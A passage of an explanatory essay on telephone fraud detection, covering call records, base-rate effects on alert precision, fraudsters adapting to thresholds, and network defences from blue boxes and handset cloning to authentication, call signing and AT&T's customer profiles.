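# Telecom fraud detection against adaptive fraudsters, and its lessons for monitoring AI misuse

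## How telephone fraud makes money and what a detector sees

Telecommunications fraud is the deceptive use of a telephone network to make calls without paying, to collect money from the companies that carry them, or to call without leaving a trace. It developed alongside automatic dialling. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, began to automate long-distance calls in the 1950s, and in 1957 an enthusiast named Joe Engressia found that he could control the lines that routed them by whistling at certain frequencies. Engressia did it out of curiosity, but others built devices that used the same knowledge to make free calls. AT&T has been closing such loopholes ever since, and fraudsters have kept finding new ones. Becker, Volinsky and Wilks (2009) describe this history from inside AT&T's research department in *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications*. Their account is now relevant to companies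 that run AI models, which also have to find a few abusers among a great many honest users.

The Communications Fraud Control Association, an industry body, estimated worldwide losses at $41.82 billion for 2025, up from $38.95 billion two years earlier. These figures come from *The Telecom Fraud Landscape in 2026*, a summary of the association's survey by TNS, a company that sells anti-fraud services. The estimates are less precise than the decimals suggest. As Bolton and Hand (2002) point out in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, operators have a reason to estimate high if they want tougher laws and low if they want to keep customers calm.

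### How a call becomes a bill

An international call passes through several companies. The caller's operator hands it to a transit operator, which carries traffic between networks and may pass it to another transit operator before it reaches the operator that serves the person being called. Each company keeps a call detail record, which lists who called whom, when, for how long and by which route (and, for a mobile call, from which cell). The switches that connect the call write these records, and each operator collects them for its billing system. Fraud analysts therefore work with data designed for billing, which doesn't include what the callers said.

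Operators send retail bills to customers, often at the end of the month, and wholesale bills to each other, because each operator pays the next one to complete the call. *SoK*, a survey of fraud in telephone networks by Sahin, Francillon and colleagues, follows the money through a call that costs the customer $1. The caller's operator keeps 20 cents, two transit operators keep 20 cents each, and the operator at the far end receives the last 40 cents as its termination fee.

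A customer who pays monthly is in effect borrowing from the operator, so operators check the identity and finances of these customers more strictly than those of prepaid customers. For each call, an operator knows only its immediate neighbours in the chain of operators carrying it, the number being called, and a calling number that may be missing or false. A full record exists only once the call is over, although AT&T could also use the signalling data that sets calls up. Sahin and colleagues note that when customers travelled abroad, the home operator waited about four hours for the foreign network's records, even after the industry built a system to speed them up.

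### Where the profit lies

Becker and colleagues' one easy rule for finding new fraud is to follow the money, which leads mostly to international calls because they cost the most. A fraudster who steals these calls can sell them cheaply and keep everything the buyer pays. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, describes a street trade in calls, card numbers and stolen accounts, in which the seller keeps selling until the operator shuts the service down.

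If the caller in the $1 example never pays, the operator still owes the other companies 80 cents in cash. It loses the remaining 20 cents only if the caller would have bought the call at full price. Bolton and Hand similarly distinguish "hard currency", real money that somebody other than the fraudster pays out, from "soft currency", the value of the stolen service. Estimates that mix the two will differ widely even when everyone reports honestly.

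Some fraudsters make money without having to find buyers. They obtain a premium-rate number, whose provider pays them a share of the revenue from every incoming minute, and then call it from stolen accounts. Sahin and colleagues cite an estimate that the international form of this scheme caused $10.76 billion in losses in 2015. Other fraudsters care less about the price of a call than about being traced. Cahill and colleagues mention organisations that want to communicate without leaving records that lead back to them. If they use a stolen or falsely registered line, their calls are recorded under somebody else's name.

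Fraudsters can also profit from price gaps. The termination fee in the example is 40 cents. If a local mobile call in the destination country costs 5 cents, a dishonest transit operator can carry the call there over the internet, feed it into a SIM box (a device holding many SIM cards, which makes the call look local), and keep the remaining 35 cents. The caller pays as usual, but the operator at the far end and any transit company that the route bypassed lose money. A detector can't rely on unpaid bills to find this fraud, because whoever runs the box can pay for every local call and still profit.

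### Two kinds of fraudulent account

It matters a great deal to a detector whether the account ever had an honest user.

In superimposition fraud, the fraudster adds calls to a legitimate customer's account, for example by cloning the customer's handset, reading a calling-card number over someone's shoulder, or getting into a company's switchboard through a badly protected voicemail box. The customer keeps making calls too, so the fraud appears as a change in the account's behaviour. In one case that Becker and colleagues plot, calls to a single foreign country, many of them exactly 45 minutes long, ran outside business hours for nearly two weeks on top of the customer's normal pattern. Comparing the account with its own history would have revealed the change. This comparison works less well against "tumbling", in which a phone rotates through many customers' identities, so that successive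 calls are charged to different accounts and no account changes much.

In subscription fraud, someone opens an account with no intention of paying, often under a false or stolen identity. Every call on the account is fraudulent, so there is no change from honest to fraudulent use to detect. As Cahill and colleagues observe, a method that needs 30 days of honest calls before it can start has nothing to learn from. The operator sees a new customer who uses the telephone heavily, as many honest new customers do.

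Subscription fraud eventually shows up as an unpaid bill, though that is not conclusive evidence. Becker and colleagues note the fine line between customers who do not intend to pay and customers who cannot. The difference is intent, which call detail records do not capture. The 2025 survey figures that TNS reports include $5.31 billion for subscription fraud under true or stolen identities and $4.89 billion for customers who never meant to pay, compared with $4.73 billion for account takeover, the leading category most similar to superimposition.

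### From call record to blocked line

A detector first turns records into suspicion scores. Some rules are very simple and flag a phone that appears in two distant places in quick succession, two calls that overlap on one line, or a call that lasts for hours. Others compare a customer's recent calls with a stored profile of normal use. A high score means the activity is unusual or resembles earlier fraud. It seldom proves fraud by itself, and Bolton and Hand treat it as a reason to investigate.

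When a score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert. In the system AT&T put into service in 1998, many small detection programs could raise alerts on the same telephone number, and software grouped these into a single case and helped prioritize the cases. An analyst then looked at the calls in a table or plot and weighed the money at stake against the work involved and the chance of a false alert. If a company's switchboard looked compromised, the analyst phoned the company, advised it on securing the equipment and offered to block traffic in the meantime. The analysts' verdicts went back to the people who tuned the detectors.

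AT&T kept a person in this chain because the same calling pattern can be fraud for one customer and ordinary business for another, and a mistaken block can cut off a firm's telephones. Human review also let the software be fairly crude, since its alerts only had to serve as clues.

The later steps affect how well the whole system works. Cahill and colleagues complain that designers tend to ignore how cases are ranked, which makes their performance estimates unrealistic. A correct alert saves no money while it waits at the bottom of a queue. Bolton and Hand recommend that operators report the average time from the start of a fraud to its detection, along with the share of frauds they eventually catch.

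### Why most alerts are false

Recall is the share of fraud that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A detector can have very high recall but low precision, usually because the base rate, the share of accounts that are fraudulent, is low.

Suppose an operator has a million accounts, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of fraudulent accounts (its recall) and 1% of honest ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Of these 10,890 alerts, 900 are correct, so the detector's precision is 8.3%.

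In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the false-alarm term is much larger than the other term, so better recall does little for precision. Bolton and Hand describe a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. With the same 1 in 1,000 base rate, only about 9 in 100 of its flags are correct. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the operator in the earlier example could lower *f* to 0.1% and keep its 90% recall, precision would rise to 47%. Usually it cannot keep its recall, because the simple way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which lets more fraud through.

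Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. It may be fine if an analyst spends two minutes looking at a plot, but automatic disconnection would cut off eleven honest customers for every fraudster. Bolton and Hand therefore recommend a graded response, with immediate and expensive investigation for the highest scores and cheap observation for those that are only somewhat unusual.

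Nobody can measure recall directly, because analysts can count the false alerts they investigate but not the frauds that never raised an alert.

### Fraudsters who watch the detector

These calculations assume that fraudsters will keep behaving the same way, but adaptive fraudsters observe which calls or accounts the operator blocks and change what they do.

Becker and colleagues describe how fraudsters probe a rule that raises an alert when calls to one country within an hour reach a certain number and average length. The fraudsters begin with short calls and, if nothing happens, make longer ones until the operator cuts them off. The block protects the operator, but it also shows the fraudsters roughly where the limit is, so they can stay below it on the next line. According to Cahill and colleagues, more sophisticated fraudsters expect thresholds and keep their activity on any one account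 below them, so they may not need to probe at all.

A fraudster blocked by one carrier could also switch to another, since callers in the United States could choose among hundreds of long-distance carriers. A careful operator benefits when fraudsters leave, but its detector will look worse. If half the fraudulent accounts in the worked example moved to a competitor, the unchanged detector's precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%.

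How fast fraudsters adapt is harder to establish, partly because operators have good reason not to publish their methods. In *Fraud has scaled. Have our defences?*, a talk at a European regulators' workshop, telecom executive Alksnis (2026) claimed that "Fraudsters iterate in weeks; rules in years", and that scam-call traffic recovered within two months after Europol dismantled 12 call centres in 2024. Alksnis made these claims while asking for lighter legal constraints, and the recovery could as easily reflect new gangs as existing gangs that had adapted. Bolton and Hand note that many new fraudsters don't know about the methods that caught their predecessors, so an operator has to keep its old detectors running alongside the new ones.

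Honest customers change too. They move house, take jobs with foreign clients, or have a relative move to Peru. Machine learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for any change in the process that generates the data. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) describes that process by how common each class is and what its members look like. She attributes drift in telephone fraud both to adversaries trying to overcome the controls and to legitimate users whose habits change.

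Ordinary drift changes what honest accounts look like, for reasons unrelated to the detector. It tends to produce extra false alarms, which analysts notice because they have to handle them. In adversarial drift, fraudsters move towards whatever the detector misses, which lowers recall, and the only sign may be fewer alerts. The common remedies work better for ordinary drift. Most of them, as Žliobaitė notes, assume that the next data will come from the same source as the latest data. That is reasonable when habits change slowly, but not when a fraudster has just found the threshold. The operator can't solve this simply by updating the detector faster, because a detector that adapts too readily will start to treat the fraud as the customer's normal behaviour.

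The table lists the main telephone defences with the response each one met, or the opening it left.

| Defence | Response or remaining opening |
|---|---|
| Control signals moved off the voice channel | Outsiders later gained access to the signalling network |
| Secret key in each SIM card | Impostors persuade the operator to issue a replacement card |
| Signed caller identity | Cheap numbers, easy to discard before anyone blacklists them |
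| Fixed usage thresholds | Short calls, and little use of any one account |
| Customer profiles | New accounts with no past to compare |
| Tracing returning debtors by the numbers they call | New names and addresses, but many of the same contacts |
| Detection of SIM boxes | Cards that imitate ordinary customers |
| Faster exchange of roaming records | Heavy calling within the remaining four hours |
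| Blocking by one operator | A move to another operator |

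## Prevention built into the network: signalling, handset authentication and signed calls

Fraud detectors look for fraud in calls that the network has already accepted. Telephone companies have also built checks into the network that block certain fraudulent calls. These checks need no analyst or profile of normal behaviour, and a good one can end an entire method of fraud. But each check tests only one fact about a call, and fraudsters have repeatedly found ways to fake that fact or places where nobody tests it.

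### Control tones in the voice channel

In the American long-distance network of the 1960s, switches commonly sent each other instructions over the same circuit that carried the conversation. An idle trunk (a line between two exchanges) carried a steady tone of 2,600 hertz. To place a call, a switch stopped the tone and then sent the number as a series of short tone pairs. The equipment at the far end checked only the pitch, so it could not distinguish a tone sent by another switch from one played into a customer's telephone.

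Joe Engressia found this weakness by whistling. Others built "blue boxes", which produced the tones electronically. The user dialled a free number, which opened a trunk to a distant switch, and then played 2,600 hertz into the mouthpiece. The distant switch dropped the free call as if the caller had hung up, but the local exchange kept the line open because the caller had not. When the tone stopped, the distant switch prepared for a new call, and the user keyed in any number in tone pairs. The billing equipment at the caller's end recorded a call to a free number.

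AT&T could look for blue boxes by listening for control tones where none belonged, or by checking for improbably long calls to free numbers. It could not simply change the tones, because switches all over the country responded to them. The tones were not secret either, since AT&T's engineers had published the frequencies in a technical journal.

In 1976 AT&T began to move the instructions off the voice circuit and onto a separate data network between the switches. On trunks converted to this system, a 2,600-hertz tone was just noise in the conversation, so blue boxes no longer worked. The old trunks took many years to disappear.

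Separate signalling kept customers away from the controls, but it did little to check who was sending the instructions. The international standard that followed, Signalling System No. 7, was designed on the assumption that only telephone companies would connect to it and that they could trust each other. Far more firms are connected now, and outsiders have found ways to get access through them. In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used such access to redirect customers' text messages, including the codes that banks send to authorise transfers.

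### Invented identities

Analogue mobile phones again exposed network controls to customers, this time by radio. The network could identify a wired telephone by its line, but a mobile phone had to identify itself by sending a mobile identification number (in effect its telephone number) and an electronic serial number set at the factory. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, a study from the telephone company NYNEX, explain that a phone periodically broadcast both numbers unencrypted whenever it was on.

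The first fraudsters to exploit this made a phone cycle through invented serial numbers, so they didn't need to eavesdrop for real ones. The invented numbers often appeared to belong to visitors from another operator's area. An operator that let a visitor's call proceed before hearing from the visitor's home operator would learn too late that no such customer existed. According to *The Crime Defined*, a glossary of these methods in the trade newspaper RCR Wireless, replacing one component let a fraudster generate up to 48,000 possible serial numbers.

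Operators responded with pre-call validation, a standard way for networks to confirm the pair of numbers with the home operator before connecting the call. According to the glossary, it "virtually eliminated" this kind of fraud. But validation checked only whether the pair belonged to a real customer, so fraudsters started using real customers' pairs.

### Copied identities

A reader that could collect these pairs cost $700 to $2,000, according to *Attacks on Cellular Systems* by Ko of GTE Laboratories, which the American mobile industry had chosen to analyse its fraud problem. Thieves took their readers to bridges and highways, where many phones passed, and programmed the numbers they captured into other phones. The network then billed calls from these clones to the legitimate customers.

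The software for doing this was easy to copy, and by mid-1995 the street price of a cloned phone had fallen from $1,500 to $500 or less. The estimate is from Tom McClure, who directed fraud management at the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), in RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight*. McClure added that some phones could hold up to 100 stolen pairs. Users of these phones could tumble again, this time through identities that passed validation.

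Ko puts the industry's fraud losses at $365 million in 1994 and at least $500 million in 1995. Each was about 2.6% of that year's revenue, so losses grew roughly as fast as the industry.

New York was among the worst places for fraud. Late in 1994 Cellular One, a carrier in Washington, D.C., installed software to look for suspicious use. It found so many fraudulent calls from the New York area that it suspended normal roaming there for about three weeks to clear the backlog. Cellular One's customers could then call out from New York only through an operator, at a higher price, though emergency calls remained free, according to RCR Wireless' *D.C.'s Cellular One Suspends Roaming in New York City*.

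### The New York PIN episode

NYNEX first offered its mobile customers a personal identification number (PIN) in July 1994. To make a call, a customer dialled the phone number, pressed SEND, entered the four-digit PIN and pressed SEND again. The phone sent its identity on a control channel but the PIN on the voice channel, so a thief who listened only to the control channel captured the identity without the PIN.

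Cloning around New York escalated that autumn. In January 1995, NYNEX and Bell Atlantic Mobile, which were about to merge their mobile businesses, designated the area a "fraud protection zone". Bell Atlantic's customers from Washington, Baltimore, Pittsburgh and greater Philadelphia now needed a PIN to make calls in New York at standard roaming rates.

Reported cloning cases fell from 4,000 in January to fewer than 500 in July across all of Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile's markets, from Maine to South Carolina. Nick Arcuri, the merged company's vice president of fraud control, gave these counts in RCR Wireless' *East Coast Fights Phone Fraud with Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile*. This is a drop of at least 87%, which the company described as more than 80%. A company press release also claimed a reduction of more than 80% for New York and New Jersey alone.

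It is hard to say how much of this was due to the PINs. About 70% of subscribers used them, but the company had also installed software to detect unusual calling, and Arcuri credited the PINs, the software and the protection zone together. Corsair, which sold a competing technology, put the effect of PINs at 35%. Bell Atlantic had claimed the same figure for its own efforts in late 1994, before the protection zone existed.

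RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*, from February 1996, repeats the 80% fall from January to July 1995 and attributes it to New York, but Arcuri conceded in the same article that fraud there and in Philadelphia was rising again. Arcuri gave no figure for the rise and called the picture across the company's markets "a mixed bag". The article's date is inferred from RCR Wireless' *Time Trippin'*, a retrospective that lists it beside stories on the newly signed Telecommunications Act.

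Fraudsters had found two ways around the PIN, one of which was to intercept it. The phone sent the same four digits unencrypted on every call, so a thief who could follow a call from the control channel to the voice channel needed to capture them only once. This took better equipment, but Ko reports that devices existed that could read a phone's identity numbers and PIN in real time.

The other way was to scan numbers in one market and sell the cloned phones in another, where the network might not require a PIN and the home operator's detection software might not cover the calls. A customer in Louisville could have a clone running in Miami and learn of it only when the bill arrived. These clones cost the home operator more than clones used on its own network, because it had to pay the other operator for the calls.

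These dates show roughly how long the defence worked. Cases were still low in July 1995, but by February 1996, a little over a year after the protection zone began, the company was admitting a resurgence. Cases may have started rising again well before February, since companies rarely announce such setbacks quickly.

PINs also annoyed customers, and some in the industry thought subscribers shouldn't be responsible for fighting fraud. Ameritech, a Midwestern operator, removed PINs even after finding that they cut its local fraud costs by 95%. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Ameritech Cellular announces new protection for customers*, the replacement required no action from the customer.

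### Recognising the transmitter

Radio fingerprinting also required no effort from customers and worked with the phones they already owned. Manufacturing variations make each transmitter slightly different. According to Urgent Communications' *Fight cellular cloning with a fraud control system*, the equipment measured how quickly and evenly the signal rose to full power in the first fraction of a second of a call, and how its frequency shifted before it settled. A computer compared these measurements with a stored record for the legitimate phone with that serial number. If they differed enough, the system disconnected the call.

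The check therefore tested a physical property of the handset, which a thief couldn't copy by writing down numbers. David Hoogerwerf of Cellular Technical Services, which made one such system, doubted that anyone would imitate the signal on a large scale, because it would cost too much. He thought the most vulnerable step was registering the fingerprint. If an operator recorded a clone's signal as the customer's, the system would accept the clone from then on.

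The reported results of fingerprinting were impressive, but most came from the companies selling it. Corsair said that its PhonePrint system was ending 1.2 million fraudulent calls a month in Los Angeles in 1995, and Urgent Communications reports that fraud fell by as much as 85% where operators installed it. The number of disconnected calls may overstate how much fraud a system prevents, because a fraudster who is cut off may redial. Fingerprinting also has the same trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms as any other detector, because the operator must choose how large a difference to tolerate. It worked only at cell sites that had the equipment, so a clone could still roam to a market without it.

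### A secret the phone never sends

Cryptographic authentication dealt with interception directly. The network and the phone share a secret key, programmed into the phone once. When the phone tries to make a call, the network sends it a random number, called the challenge. The phone combines the challenge with its key and returns the result. The network does the same calculation and connects the call only if the two results match.

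In symbols, if *K* is the key, *R* the challenge and *f* the function that combines them, the phone returns

response = *f*(*K*, *R*)

An eavesdropper can hear *R* and the response, but never *K*. Each call uses a new *R*, so an old response no longer works. A PIN was the same for every call, so an eavesdropper who heard it once could reuse it.

The security depends on *f* being hard to reverse. If *f* were multiplication, with a key of 37 and a challenge of 12, the phone would send 444, and anyone listening could divide 444 by 12 to recover the key. A usable function has to mix the key and the challenge so thoroughly that an eavesdropper can't work out the key in any practical amount of time, even from a long record of challenges and responses.

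Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile (1996) launched authentication in New York and northern New Jersey in May 1996 and extended it to other cities that year. Customers with suitable phones no longer needed a PIN in those areas. McClure, citing studies by the industry's fraud task force, predicted that the technology would "confound bandits for about twenty years".

By March 1997, fraud had fallen 70% since the launch, according to Bell Atlantic NYNEX Mobile (1997), with decreases of 74% on its own network and 57% in roaming. The company had also introduced radio fingerprinting in the same period, so its figures don't separate the effects of the two defences. The smaller fall in roaming is consistent with either defence, because each protected roaming customers only where the other operator had installed it and connected its system to the customer's home network.

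Old equipment was the main obstacle. Fawcett and Provost report that about thirty million phones in the United States could not perform authentication, when the industry had only about forty million subscribers. An operator could hardly cut off most of its customers, so it had to keep accepting these phones, and thieves could keep cloning them. Small operators also had little reason to upgrade. McClure asked why a carrier would spend $10,000 on equipment "to fix a $2,000 problem". But a small operator that left its network open exposed every other operator whose customers could use that network.

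Digital networks largely removed this obstacle, because operators could require authentication from the start. Many of these networks store the authentication key in the SIM card. An impostor who can't copy the card can still call the operator, pretend to be the customer and ask for a replacement.

### How far the losses really fell

According to the CTIA, fraud cost the American wireless industry more than $800 million in 1996, or 4% of revenue, and about $150 million in 1998, or less than 0.5% of revenue. *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999), written for RCR Wireless, reports both these figures and the doubts of people who worked on fraud.

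Some fraud may have been recorded as bad debt. Michelle Wheeler of Lightbridge, which sold anti-fraud services, pointed out that operators could count cloning fairly easily, but that subscription fraud looks like an ordinary customer failing to pay. Kimberly Eubank of BellSouth repeated, without vouching for it, a rule of thumb that about a third of bad debt was really unrecognised subscription fraud. Airtime had also become cheaper, so the same number of stolen minutes produced a smaller loss. McClure himself acknowledged that a growing industry makes fraud look smaller as a percentage, and that competition spreads the losses among more companies. There was also no standard method of counting fraud.

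Some of these objections to the claim that authentication worked are stronger than others. Falling prices could explain the whole decline in dollars only if they fell by about four-fifths in two years. The industry's growth affects the percentage but not the dollar total. Bad debt is a serious problem for the total but a much smaller one for cloning, because a real customer is billed for unfamiliar calls and complains.

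Early in 1996, the Yankee Group analyst Phillip Redman put cloning at about half of all cellular fraud. Urgent Communications gives a figure of $650 million a year, which would be about four-fifths of the 1996 total. Cloning therefore cost roughly $400 million to $650 million a year. In 1998, all technical fraud, including cloning, made up half the total, or about $75 million. Even with a generous allowance for falling prices, losses from cloning collapsed.

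By the same arithmetic, the remaining losses fell from between $150 million and $400 million to about $75 million, although authentication does not stop people from opening accounts under false names. We would expect this fall if operators were recording some of this fraud as bad debt. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, later told consumers that authentication was very effective against cloning, and cited an industry estimate of more than $150 million a year for subscriber fraud alone. Wheeler compared the contest to table tennis. In the trade report *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game*, Gregson (1997) was already calling subscription fraud "the successor to cloning".

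### Signing the caller's number

Handset authentication protects an operator from people who use its network at someone else's expense, but it doesn't protect the people who answer the phone from fraudulent callers. A scammer can pay for every call and still profit by displaying a false number, such as that of the victim's bank. Internet telephony made this "spoofing" easy, because the caller's equipment can supply the number the recipient sees.

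The American industry's answer, organised in 2018, is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The provider that puts a call onto the network attaches a message, digitally signed with a private key, that contains the calling number, the provider's identity and a grade called an attestation level. The receiving provider uses the matching public key to confirm that the message came from the named provider and was not altered on the way.

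The grade depends on what the signing provider claims to know. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, sets out the criteria.

| Level | Provider put the call onto the network | Provider can identify its customer | Provider has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
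| C (gateway) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

An international gateway, for example, gives level C to a call that it receives from abroad, because it has no relationship with the caller.

The cryptography proves which provider vouched for the call, but not that the provider did so truthfully. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023), which proposes an alternative, notes that the caller's number still rests on the carrier's "word of mouth". The technical standard lets each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. In 2024 Lingo Telecom gave A-level signatures to 3,978 spoofed robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

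Honest providers can also have trouble knowing who is calling or who holds the number. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, which has no direct knowledge of who holds the numbers. Or a provider may sell service through a chain of resellers and sign calls from people it has never dealt with. The FCC calls this the "knowledge gap" and believes that bad actors exploit it.

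### Unwanted calls with valid signatures

The FCC's May 2026 proposal collects recent figures on how often bad calls carry valid signatures. Most of the figures come from companies and trade groups with an interest in the rules, and they measure different things.

Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had A-level signatures. The share was 93.4% among the providers that signed the most robocalls, though this group is not representative of all providers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had A- or B-level signatures.

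Nobody can have a verified right to use an invalid number, so a provider that gives an A attestation to a call from one is either mistaken or lying, whatever the purpose of the call. TNS found that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers. For carriers outside the top tier, the figure was 57%.

An A-level signature is a reason to trust a call only if illegal calls carry one less often than legal calls do, so these percentages need a comparison with calls in general. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, compiled from its customers' networks, put the share of all arriving calls with an A at 30.1%. Compared with that, Numeracle's 48% would make an A a mild warning sign. But TNS reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, and that 93% of the signed calls were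 at level A, which means about 79% of all those carriers' calls to each other had an A. Compared with that, 48% would make an A mildly reassuring. The samples differ too much for either conclusion to be safe, and under either comparison an A is far from enough to settle whether to trust a call.

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because the system works only on networks that use internet technology, and some calls pass through older links. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025) shows that the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49.3% in October 2024 to 40.4% the following June, even as more providers began signing. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a proposal to send the signature separately, over the internet, and have the receiving provider match it to the call. Until a method like this is in general use, a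 missing signature is weak evidence of fraud, because so many legitimate calls have lost theirs.

Providers that sign calls falsely have faced little risk of permanently losing their signing rights at the hands of STI-GA, the industry authority that governs the system. According to STI-GA (2026), more than 1,900 providers were taking part by the end of 2025, including over 550 that joined that year. During 2025 the system's administrator revoked the signing rights of 99 providers for not paying their fees and another 99 for not supplying the revenue data used to calculate fees, though many of these later returned. Seven more faced revocation after the FCC deleted their entries from a database of providers. The authority told FCC staff that on its own initiative it had permanently revoked signing rights only over fees and missing data. The providers it had dealt with over improper signatures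 corrected the violations and kept or regained their rights.

Whether call signing has failed depends on what it was expected to do. The FCC decided in 2022 to judge it by how well it authenticated the caller's number, and FCC staff found that year that it was effective as designed, provided that companies applied it properly. The trade groups INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) describe illegal robocalls as "persistently high" despite widespread deployment. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of international spam calls, recounts how researchers who had welcomed the technology in 2020 later published explanations of why it had failed to reduce call volume. STI-GA says that signing was "never meant to be a silver bullet" but that it helps investigators trace a call to its origin faster when the signature names the originating provider.

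### What a truthful signature leaves open

If every provider signed calls truthfully and every signature arrived intact, callers could no longer display a bank's number without the bank's permission. Signing would end that deception, much as authentication ended most cloning. But a fraudster could still rent a number, give the provider a real name and address, and call people with a false story about a tax debt. The provider would know the customer and would have assigned the number itself, so it could correctly give the call an A attestation.

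The same limit applies to the earlier defences. A challenge and response proves that a phone holds the right key, but doesn't show whether the buyer intends to pay. Identifying a caller still helps after a fraud, because the operator can refuse a known offender and the police can find them. But it deters less when a new number or company name costs little and the offender can abandon the old one before complaints accumulate.

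Regulators are now trying to make identities harder to replace and to hold companies responsible for the companies they do business with. The FCC's 2026 proposal would require the governing authority to vet providers before they can sign calls, and require providers to investigate the companies that send them traffic. In September 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general urged the FCC to demand better vetting (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to American telephone numbers. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, describes the measure as aimed at both scam calls and espionage.

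Part of the FCC's May proposal goes beyond identity. It would require the governing authority to collect information from the companies that analyse call traffic and the industry group that traces illegal calls, and to act on what it learned about particular providers. A provider could then lose its right to sign calls because of the calls it had carried, even if its paperwork was in order.

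## Usage thresholds and customer profiles

A fraudulent call can pass every check built into the network, and the operator then has to detect it from the pattern of calls on the account. The oldest way to do this is to set a fixed threshold on usage. AT&T turned to customer profiles in the 1990s, after years of trying to make thresholds work.

### Fixed limits

AT&T's early detection software counted the calls and minutes on each line over a set period, such as an hour, and raised an alert if the totals exceeded preset limits. This was easy to program because billing software already adds up calls by account and period. Cahill and colleagues suspect that thresholds are popular for this reason and because their logic is easy to follow.

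A rule that limits total usage per period is checked only when the period ends. Becker and colleagues point out that with hourly totals, a fraud runs for 30 minutes on average before the software checks it. The total also resets to zero each period. If the limit is 40 minutes an hour, a call from 1:25 to 2:35 uses 35 minutes in each hour and raises no alert.

Customers differ too much for one limit to suit them all. If a limit is low enough to catch fraud on a small shop's line, a large company will exceed it every day. AT&T responded by setting separate limits for each hour of the day, each day of the week and each country called. Twenty-four hours, seven days and 180 countries make 30,240 combinations, and one of AT&T's early systems had about 30,000 thresholds.

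Somebody had to choose all these thresholds and update them as traffic changed. The system still applied the same 30,000 thresholds to the shop and the large company. AT&T could have divided customers into types and set separate thresholds for each, but every new division multiplies their number. Becker and colleagues observe that there would eventually be more thresholds than customers, at which point it is simpler to give each customer a personal threshold.

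### How fraudsters find a limit

A common limit is also easier for fraudsters to discover, because what they learn on one line applies to all the others. Suppose the limit is somewhere between 0 and 120 minutes a day. A fraudster with several lines uses the first for 60 minutes, then tries 30 on the next if the operator blocks the first, or 90 if it doesn't. Each trial halves the remaining range, so after four trials the fraudster knows the limit to within 7.5 minutes and has lost at most four lines.

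In practice, a fraudster would estimate the threshold less precisely and would tend to guess too high, because AT&T's analysts reviewed an alert before anyone blocked the line, so the block came some time after usage crossed the limit. Becker and colleagues say only that fraudsters "may even be able to infer" a threshold, and neither they nor Cahill and colleagues measure how often this happens. The claim rests on the experience of people who ran or designed these systems.

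A usage limit hinders fraudsters even when they know what it is. If they can use each line for only 40 minutes a day, they need at least ten lines to sell 400 minutes a day, and they have to steal or register every one. But the limit restricts only the fraud on each line, so it doesn't cap total fraud if new lines are easy to get.

### AT&T's customer profiles

In 1995 researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories began to build a profile, which they called a signature, for every customer's telephone number. Each signature recorded how often the customer made calls, how long the calls lasted, and how they were spread across hours of the day and days of the week. It also recorded the regions, countries and numbers the customer called most, and how the calls were billed. A signature took up only about 500 bytes, so the software could check it during each call without searching through old records.

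A separate profile described fraud in general. As each call came in, the software compared it with both profiles. If the call looked more like the customer's usual behaviour, the software updated the customer's profile with it. If it looked substantially more like fraud, the software added to a fraud score for that phone number and raised an alert once the score passed a threshold. The software also reduced every score each day, so a few odd calls spread over several months would not add up to an alert.

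Cahill and colleagues, who developed similar profiles at Bell Labs when it belonged to the equipment maker Lucent, give a formula for the comparison. If *A*(*x*) is the probability of a call like *x* under the customer's profile, and *F*(*x*) is its probability under the fraud profile, then

call score = log(*F*(*x*) / *A*(*x*))

Suppose that 20% of known fraudulent calls go abroad at night. If only 1% of a customer's calls do, such a call scores log 20, or about 3.0. If the customer is an importer who makes 20% of their calls abroad at night, it scores zero. A call that is equally rare under both profiles also scores zero, so an unusual call raises the score only if it resembles earlier fraud.

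The software scores each feature of the call and adds the scores together, so a familiar feature can offset a suspicious one. An hour-long mobile call, for instance, is less suspicious if it comes from a region where the customer often makes calls. This presumably helps a fraudster who knows the customer's habits and keeps to the usual hours and places.

Because the score is a ratio, it means the same thing for the shop and the large company, and a few limits on the score can replace thousands of limits on usage. Statistical theory shows that no other score separates fraudulent from legitimate calls better, provided that both profiles are accurate. However, the fraud profile comes from past cases. A new kind of fraud may resemble neither the customer's calls nor earlier fraud, so it will score low. The operator can guard against this by using a fraud profile that treats every kind of call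 as equally likely. Anything unusual for the customer then scores high, but there will probably be more false alarms.

### How quickly old calls lose their weight

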